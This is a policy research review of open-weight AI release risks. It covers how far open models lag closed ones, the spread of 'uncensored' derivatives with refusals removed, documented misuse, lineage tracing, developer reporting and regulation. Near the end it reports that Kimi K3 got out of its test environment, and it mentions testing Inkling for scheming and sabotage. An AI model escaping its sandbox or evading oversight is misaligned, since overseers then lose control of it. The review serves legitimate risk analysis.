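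The argument that a release helps defenders is also hard to combine with the argument that it adds little to what is already available. If closed models already help attackers so much that one more release hardly matters, they presumably help defenders at least as much. Someone who makes both arguments has to explain why defenders need the open-weight model and attackers don't. Sometimes there is a reason, such as a security team having data it can't send to another company. A team may also work on exploits that a closed model refuses to help with, but attackers may need an open-weight model for the same reason.

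### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If equally capable open-weight models always appeared soon after closed ones, withholding any one model's weights would delay access to its capabilities only briefly. Several groups have tried to measure this lag. The estimates NTIA collected from companies and advocacy groups in 2024 ranged from about six months to a year and a half, though Meta and others thought no general figure was possible.

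UK AISI released its first public estimate for hacking in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and 8 suited an expert. It also tested models on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones".

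On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

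That range makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look slightly better than it is. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even then. UK AISI gives less weight to the networks because it has fewer of them, and because it can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

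The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, while UK AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. This difference affects marginal risk because two models with the same score can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. On any task DeepSeek V4-Pro can solve, an attacker gets about 45 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

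The true lag may be a little shorter, because UK AISI put only limited work into eliciting the open-weight models' full capabilities. In December, it reported that the lag was roughly unchanged, with Kimi K3.1 Pro matching a closed model from June.

In May 2026, CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with models released only two months before it.

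Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open models lagged the best closed models by about three months on average. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). On hacking alone, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

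| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best available since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several subjects | About 6 months |
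| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best available | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo | General index | About 6 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they concern different models. In Raschka's two figures, which come from the same index on the same day, the best American open-weight model was twice as far behind as the best Chinese one.

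The gap between open-weight and leading models also varies by subject, but not in a consistent direction. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's figures suggest that GLM-5.3, by contrast, had a longer lag in hacking than the general average. Different hacking tests may explain this, or the closed models' large improvement in spring 2026 may have left open-weight models further behind.

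Developers can make a lag look shorter by choosing favourable tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included some whose questions are not public. The choice of benchmarks made a large difference to DeepSeek V4-Pro's results.

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
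| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% |

Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek trained the model on public questions or very similar ones, although the model also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The mathematics and science tests are also so easy for current models that nearly all of them score above 90%, so a better model can't score much higher. CAISI's results don't show how much each explanation matters. Either way, a lag estimated from familiar, nearly solved tests will probably be too short.

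An open-weight model's measured lag can differ by a month depending on the date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, according to Raschka, and 93 days behind on December 3, though the model had not changed. A lag measured to the present day grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

All these figures also depend on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only models the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Including private or restricted models, such as Mythos Preview, would show a longer lag behind what companies can build, but wouldn't change how far open models trail what an ordinary customer can buy.

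### What a lag is good for

A lag shows which older closed model today's best open-weight model matches. Defenders want to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one, and the lag predicts this only if progress stays regular. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

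Nor does a lag in months say how large the difference in ability is. Mozilla's figures allow a rough conversion. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every $T$ months, and open-weight models are $L$ months behind, closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

$$r = 2^{L/T}$$

Mozilla estimates the lag $L$ at 4.4 months and the doubling time $T$ at 5.5 months, which gives a factor of 1.74. If the doubling time for closed models halved, the same lag would give a factor of about 3. The difference in ability can therefore grow even if the lag stays constant.

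Mozilla also finds that open-weight models double their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed models do. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, or at least far from established, because Epoch AI's average lag grew between October 2025 and May 2026, and Raschka's figures show no steady trend. In his figures, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

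For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, the lag mainly shows how long the world has had to prepare for that level of ability. If the model matches a closed one released five months ago, defenders have had five months to find flaws with similar tools. This helps only if they had access to the closed model and used it. The lag is a poor measure of marginal risk because it compares the new model with closed ones. The developer also has to consider how much better its model is than the best one people can already download, and none of the estimates in the table measures that.

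Defenders can treat the lag as a rough deadline. UK AISI describes it as a window to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. Applied to Mythos Preview, its range of 4 to 7 months would have put an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, and the model came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own tests.

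It is therefore sensible to plan for the early end of the range, though even that may be too late for some defenders. A browser maker can fix a flaw and deliver the update within weeks, but a hospital that needs a year to replace its old machines would not finish in time under any estimate in the table.

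## Observing modified models after release

When the provider of a closed model discovers that someone has used it for fraud, the provider can read the requests involved and search for other accounts that behave the same way. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of the requests people make when they run it on their own computers. Those computers don't need an internet connection, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) noted in a report on models with their safeguards removed.

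Researchers therefore rely mostly on public evidence: download counts, modified models on hosting sites, applications built on them, services that sell access, and records of crimes. Tse and colleagues also suggest watching how people abuse comparable closed models, since others may be using downloaded models in similar ways. This probably works best for careless misuse, because someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a model whose provider keeps logs.

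### Counting models without safeguards

Three studies have counted "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, which are usually models whose safeguards someone has removed. The latest, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific publishers. It used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and kept 12,360, of which 3,471 were newly modified models and 8,164 were compressed copies of such models.

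Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) also relied on keywords and found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) by September 2025. One keyword was "roleplay", so the count may include some models made for fiction without any attempt to remove their refusals.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models whose makers don't advertise the change. They built a network linking models to their training data and to the models they were derived from, then trained a program to infer from these links which models were uncensored. For example, a model fine-tuned on a dataset known to be toxic is probably uncensored. They identified 11,598 uncensored models among the 17,104 they examined.

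However, their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an original release from Mistral, so its download count is not evidence of tampering.

Two of the studies also sent harmful requests to some of the models.

| Study | Models tested | Requests per model | Uncensored models complied | Ordinary models complied |
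|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 20 uncensored, 5 ordinary | 50 | 80.0% | 19.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | 84 uncensored, 22 ordinary | 55 | 69.3% | 23.1% |

Neither sample represents all uncensored models. Sokhansanj chose one model per family and favoured large and recent ones. Lin and colleagues chose 12 models made by each of four methods, then added the models they were based on. Still, the results suggest that the "uncensored" label is usually accurate, although many of these models refuse some requests. Tech Against Terrorism found higher compliance rates in a pilot test described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

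### How the copies spread

10a Labs found that the people who remove safeguards are mostly not the people who distribute the resulting models. At least 1,055 accounts had published newly modified models, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. Distribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Each modified model had an average of 2.4 copies, often on other accounts, so deleting the first upload rarely makes a model unavailable.

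The same concentration gives hosting sites some influence. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, which included 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says copies of these models survive elsewhere but doesn't say how many. If many of the lost models were the only easily usable version, their removal mattered more than 10a Labs suggests.

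In November 2025, a new tool let people remove a model's refusals with a single command. People published about 89 newly modified models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. Sokhansanj had noticed growth slowing, in data that ended two months before the tool appeared. Some of the later increase could reflect clearer labelling, because keyword searches find only models whose publishers advertise the modification.

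Most of these models are not very capable by current standards. About 41% of the repositories 10a Labs found hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which can run on a laptop. The number of repositories is a poor measure of severe risk, because one good derivative of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would matter more than a thousand small chatbots. People have removed refusals from large models too, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

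Some derivatives are several steps removed from the original model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models derived at least twice. The original developer's documentation may be of little use to people who download these models.

### Applications and hosted services

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them and cybersecurity tools 16%. GPT-5 classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. Nobody checked a sample of its classifications by hand. An application on GitHub may have no users, so these numbers give little indication of how much harm results.

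New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of the growth came before the new tool for removing refusals and coincided with easier ways to install models. Ease of installation may therefore affect use more than the number of uncensored models does.

Uncensored models seem to be rare on mainstream hosts but sold openly by specialised companies. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications, 52 of which ran on uncensored models. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

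Companies that host modified models have little reason to share their logs with the original model's developer, and those that advertise a service without restrictions have a commercial reason not to look for misuse.

### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of misuse concerns images. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Investigators can document this misuse because the images are illegal and circulate. Comparable evidence about text is harder to collect because a scam email written by a language model looks much like any other.

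Some criminal services run on open-weight language models. Lin and colleagues cite reports that GPT-J, an early open-weight model, powered WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on underground forums. They also cite a study of 212 malicious services, which identified eight language models behind them. They found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the paid services.

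Tech Against Terrorism records terrorist plots and attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and it linked them to more than 70 deaths. The published total doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Separating them would still leave a bias. Police can ask a company for a suspect's conversations with a closed model, but to learn about a model on a suspect's own computer, they have to seize the machine and find the model, and the software may not have saved the conversations. A record based on court cases will therefore tend to undercount open-weight models.

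### Establishing where a derivative came from

If testers find a flaw in a model, they need to know which derivatives might share it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attack prompts designed for one model work better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts designed for unrelated models. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular model may also want to check that the contractor used that model.

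Publishers of modified models often name the parent model, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used this information to study family trees across 1.86 million models. But people also leave the parent out, name the wrong one or re-upload someone else's file, often without meaning to deceive. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important piece of information missing or wrong.

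Guessing the parent from general resemblance doesn't work well either. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Investigators therefore need more specific evidence, which they can get in three main ways.

**Marks in the weights.** A developer can put a hidden mark in a model before releasing it. The mark can be a secret behaviour, such as a particular answer to a particular prompt, or a faint pattern in the weights that someone with the file can look for. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, merging, compression and pruning (deleting some of the weights) can make current marks undetectable. Some marks are harder to remove, but distillation or a combination of several changes can still defeat them. Marks in the text a model writes are even weaker if they depend on special software to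 generate the text, because the user can switch to other software.

**Statistical tests of shared origin.** Developers don't need to have planned for these. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares answers, so it can work on a hosted model whose weights are hidden. Let $\mu(g,f)$ be the share of prompts on which a suspect model $g$ gives the same output as its possible parent $f$. The tester also compares $g$ with unrelated control models $c_1, \dots, c_k$, and looks for

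$$\mu(g,f) > \max_i \mu(g,c_i)$$

by more than chance would explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspect matches the controls on 40% to 45% of prompts. A 60% match with the possible parent would be good evidence of shared origin, while a 44% match would be inconclusive. Heavy fine-tuning can push a real descendant into that inconclusive range. A model trained on the parent's answers might also match it closely without containing any of its weights.

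Comparing weights directly avoids this second problem. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the patterns that training leaves in different layers of two models, after subtracting the part that any two similar models would share. The method needs both sets of weights, in compatible formats. On small models, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from models with independent origins. It also correctly treated distilled models as unrelated, since their weights have a separate history. The method correctly classified ten public versions of Llama 2, three related and seven unrelated, but seven unrelated models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 35%.

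**Reconstructing family trees.** Showing that two models are related doesn't reveal which came first or what came between them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* proposes using the effects of training data. Fine-tuning a model on some text $D$ makes that text more probable in the model's eyes, and a child that starts from the fine-tuned weights should inherit the increase. If $p_0$, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that a base model, its derivative $A$ and a possible child $B$ assign to the text used to train $A$, then

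$$\log p_B(D) - \log p_0(D) \approx \log p_A(D) - \log p_0(D)$$

If $B$ also assigns a higher probability to other text that $A$ never learned, $B$ probably came later. Further training could weaken the increase in probability that a model inherits, so long chains of modified models may be harder to reconstruct.

Merging is a bigger problem because a merged model has several parents, which an ordinary tree can't represent. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods mostly leave out merged models and don't measure how much each parent contributed. Methods that compare weights also work less well when models have different designs, and anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can change the model in ways that make the results unreliable.

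False links accumulate when investigators try to map a whole site. The 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs study form about 76 million pairs, so a test that wrongly linked only one unrelated pair in 10,000 could produce more than 7,000 false links. For now, these methods are more useful for checking a particular suspicion than for mapping all of Hugging Face.

### Testing thousands of derivatives

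Lin and colleagues estimated that installing a model takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, one machine would need 13 years to install the 700,000 language models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024, not counting the time to query them. By September 2025 the site had more than two million models of all kinds.

Each model also needs repeated tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment with 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Safety scores changed, often substantially, with random choices made during training and with a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. A single test could therefore rank two derivatives in the wrong order. Testing whether each derivative could become more dangerous with further fine-tuning would take far more resources.

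Random sampling would make some of this work manageable. By testing 400 derivatives chosen at random, testers could estimate the share that comply with most harmful requests to within about five percentage points, whether the site holds 10,000 derivatives or a million. Installing the 400 would take under three days. If testers instead chose models with probability proportional to their downloads, they could estimate the share of downloads that go to unsafe models, which is a better measure of the danger to ordinary users.

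Researchers have mostly chosen models by other means. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, starts from a list of models with one to two billion weights, ranked by number of derivatives, and typically picks three or four fine-tuned versions of each. It chooses them to cover many kinds of fine-tuning, including the removal of refusals. This is a sensible way to find different problems, but it can't show how common they are.

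Random samples have the opposite weakness. If a share $q$ of derivatives is exceptionally dangerous, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If only one of 10,000 modified models is dangerous, a random sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including it. Random sampling is therefore better suited to studying accidents and everyday misuse, where the typical modified model matters. To find the most dangerous models, testers should target likely candidates, such as models fine-tuned for hacking or biology and modified versions of the most capable releases. Neither approach covers unpublished models.

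### Little harm or little visibility

Download counts can understate use as well as overstate it, because a company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Sokhansanj also found no download figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories. The rest had 43 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38 million for a single ordinary Qwen model.

That comparison supports the view that uncensored models have so far done limited harm. Bengio and colleagues add that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many predicted terrorist uses of AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and simple technology. If open-weight models were already causing large-scale harm, more evidence would probably have appeared in court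 cases and on seized computers.

The other view is that investigators are missing most of the harm. A criminal who has fine-tuned a good hacking model has good reason to keep it private, so the public derivatives may be less worrying. Tech Against Terrorism's article accepts that terrorists like simple tools but argues that this makes models without safeguards attractive to them, because such a model on a private computer is cheap, easy to use and hard to detect.

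A short list of incidents could be misleading. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose investigators identify the model in half of all crimes committed with closed models and in only one in a hundred committed with open-weight models. Twenty recorded cases with closed models would then imply 40 crimes, while two recorded cases with open-weight models would imply 200.

A lack of recorded incidents is stronger evidence against some kinds of harm than others. An attack that killed hundreds of people would be hard to miss, even if investigators never learned that AI had helped. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, still treats such an event as yet to happen. This is evidence that no open-weight model has contributed to a recognised catastrophe of this kind. For fraud, harassment and minor hacking, a lack of recorded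 cases is much weaker evidence, because victims rarely know what software the offender used.

The record also contains little evidence about the newest models, because prosecutions often concern things people did months or years earlier, and the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public for a few months at most. Incident trackers could be more informative if they noted whether each tool was open-weight and how investigators identified it.

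## What developers report and what frameworks ask for

Most use of downloaded models is hidden, so outsiders depend heavily on what developers publish when they release a model. Two research groups have surveyed how developers evaluate open-weight models or what they report about them, and both found that tests designed for open weights are rare.

### What the reports contain

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American non-profit research institute, proposes criteria for evaluations that take account of open release. It also reviews evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria the researchers counted, and most met none. The criteria concern how developers tested their models, so a family that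 met none may still be harmless.

Casper and colleagues looked at which safety techniques developers mention. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a language model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model. They also read the reports on six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The table shows how many of the documents mention each technique as a safety measure.

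| Technique | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Making derivatives traceable | 0 | 0 |

The only model with tampering tests was gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published a separate paper. The six mentions of training data do not show that the techniques worked, because Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer wrote and did not judge effectiveness. Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences each, while IBM wrote a whole section. Some of the longer descriptions concern data for later training, but in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the filtering that best withstood fine-tuning took place at the start of training.

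Popular models tend to be small, so the table is better evidence of what ordinary users run than of what an attacker would choose. The two surveys are also not fully independent, because Casper is an author of both.

Casper and colleagues suggest that the blanks may mean that developers don't use these techniques, use them without reporting it, or don't yet have good versions available. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, since outsiders have broken nearly every method. It is much less plausible for tampering tests, because removing a small model's refusals costs little and public software for testing the result is available.

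Developers have several reasons not to report a test they have run. Details of how a model became dangerous could help an attacker, and details of the training data could help a competitor. A developer that publishes an alarming result may also look worse than one that never ran the test. A company deciding whether to use the model has no result to examine, whether the test went unreported or was never run.

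Reporting was already uneven in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. The French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. One company could therefore judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another released a similar model after minimal testing.

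### Inkling and other recent releases

The clearest improvement since April 2026 came from the American company Thinking Machines, which released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by outsiders and a fine-tuning study.

Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills, ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The tests of harmful requests paired each one with a similar-looking harmless request, which helps to show whether a model refuses too much as well as too little. Four organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons-related and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

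For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. These versions offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This goes well beyond what most developers in the two surveys reported, but it offers less evidence than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The post contains no scores, so readers can't check how close Inkling came to the models it was compared with. The fine-tuning was also narrower, since the company describes training the models to comply but not to get better at biology or hacking. Its conclusion also covers only marginal risk.

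Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has no complete standard for releasing models. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify wider access or what should stop a release, and it promises a more detailed framework.

Other developers have changed how they release models more than what they publish about them. Moonshot gave government testers access to Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, and Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Neither practice appeared in the reports that Casper and colleagues read in 2025. Early access is useful even when the findings stay private, because the developer can act on them, but the public then has little to check.

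### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a fuller account of what developers should do. Tse and colleagues adapted it from a general framework that Concordia had written with the Shanghai AI Lab, and checked each stage of that framework for measures that assume the developer still controls the model. The account covers only models near the frontier, which excludes almost all the models on Hugging Face.

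The framework defines its four dimensions of risk broadly:

- **Deployment environment ($E$)** is where and how people run the model, including the laws that apply and whether anyone supervises it.
- **Threat source ($T$)** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It includes criminals, but also careless users, faulty software and the model's own unwanted behaviour.
- **Enabling capability ($C$)** is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, without which the attack would fail.
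- **Societal resilience ($R$)** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Examples include good computer security and checks by companies that make DNA to order.

A model crosses a threshold when the exposure created by the first three exceeds what society can absorb. If $X$ stands for that exposure, the rule is

$$X(E, T, C) > R$$

The framework has no scale for any of the four, so developers and critics can use this rule to organise an argument about a release but not to settle a close case.

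It is also unclear whose resilience counts. Published weights reach every country on the same day, including those with the weakest hospitals and the oldest software. A developer that judged resilience by its home country could badly underestimate the harm elsewhere.

### Lower thresholds and repeated tests

Because a developer can't restrict who uses or changes published weights, Tse and colleagues want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. They don't say how much lower it should be. They also allow for raising it later if defenders make good use of open models.

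The argument for a lower threshold is sound, but a developer could mistakenly count the effect of fine-tuning twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model counts as dangerous if it succeeds at 50% of a set of tasks, and that fine-tuning typically adds 12 percentage points. A developer could allow for this by testing the released version of an open-weight model against a limit of 38%, or by fine-tuning the model first and keeping the limit at 50%. A model that scores 35% as released and 47% after fine-tuning passes either way. It would fail if the developer compared the 47% with the 38% limit, because that counts the improvement from fine-tuning twice. Some further reduction in the limit could still be justified, because neither method accounts for the lack of filters and account bans.

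Developers should also repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. GLM-5.3, for example, became much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 through later training alone. Repeating only the affected tests costs less than repeating them all, but the developer has to guess correctly which abilities a change could affect.

These triggers mostly concern changes the developer makes, but after release someone else may make the important change, as when Tencent's tools raised an existing model's hacking score. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold, though such a review can affect only the next release.

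### Green, yellow and red

The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. A red line marks an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, such as a specified level of help with a biological attack.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights and documentation, and follows reports of problems |
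| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take protective measures | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The green zone's condition is demanding, and it is the best part of the scheme. The risk has to be acceptable after someone has removed the model's refusals, so a developer can't satisfy the condition with refusal rates.

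The yellow zone is harder to apply. A developer can keep a model there indefinitely by offering it only through an API or to approved users. But if the developer ends staged access by publishing the weights, the restrictions that made the risk tolerable no longer apply. By then, either the evidence must support moving the model to green or the world must be better prepared. Tse and colleagues don't specify what evidence would be enough, a gap that Thinking Machines also acknowledges in its own approach.

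A model that turns out to be red after publication can't be recalled. The framework then leaves the response to hosting sites, software makers and everyone else who has to deal with the model.

### Loss of control, and Z.ai's part in the framework

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they identify because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Their general framework covers it, and they promise to add it to this list if the evidence changes.

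The omission is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They stress that a developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model, and both limits would matter if a model began to act against its users' wishes. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 got out of its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's site. The incident shows that open-weight models are capable of such behaviour, and stopping every copy would be much harder than switching off a hosted model. It doesn't show that open weights make the behaviour more likely, since closed models have behaved worse. Open weights also help researchers study these failures, so the overall effect is uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason to assess the risk, as Thinking Machines did when it asked Apollo Research to test Inkling.

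Three of the framework's eight named contributors work for Z.ai. A developer knows which tests are feasible and is more likely to follow rules it helped to write, but Z.ai also benefits from lenient rules. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, citing Z.ai's own announcement, but doesn't give the model's zone or its scores on the four dimensions. It also reserves the most intensive checks for models that surpass the best closed ones, which Z.ai's models have not generally done.

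Some of the framework's demands conflict with Z.ai's interests, including fine-tuning tests before every frontier release and full access for auditors. If Z.ai published the results of those tests and audits for its next model, readers would have better evidence of whether the framework constrains its authors.

### What European law requires

Frameworks like this one are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*). The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

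The Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation duties. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption doesn't cover frontier models. A developer can't avoid the duties for systemic risk by publishing the weights.

Providers of these models have to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the European Commission fine providers from August 2026.

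Two of these duties fit open-weight models poorly. Protecting weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them, and a developer can't report incidents it never hears about. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor, and Özcan and colleagues write that it puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act.

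The Code also asks developers to use independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The first exception resembles a comparison of marginal risk, so it is only as reliable as the evidence on the older model. The second is important because capable testers are in short supply.

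### When a modifier becomes responsible

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier should generally count as the provider if the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

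Hardly any dangerous modification would come close. Suppose the original training took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so that the limit for a modifier is $10^{25}$. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens in their longest attack on filtered models. The same attack on a model that uses 40 billion weights at a time would take

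$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 7 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the limit. Removing refusals would usually take far less.

The numerical test therefore misses people who make a model much more dangerous at little cost, although their changes may well affect systemic risk. The figure is only indicative, and a lower one would require hospitals that fine-tune a model for medical notes, along with thousands of hobbyists, to run a risk assessment meant for a large developer. A better test would be based on what the change does, for example whether the modifier trained the model on hazardous biology or deliberately removed its safeguards. Regulators would still struggle to enforce that test against people who publish anonymously.

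### The American and Chinese positions

The US has moved away from general requirements. President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting duties for advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The government has since set up a voluntary review of new AI models and has published little about it. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate face the threat of export controls or other measures.

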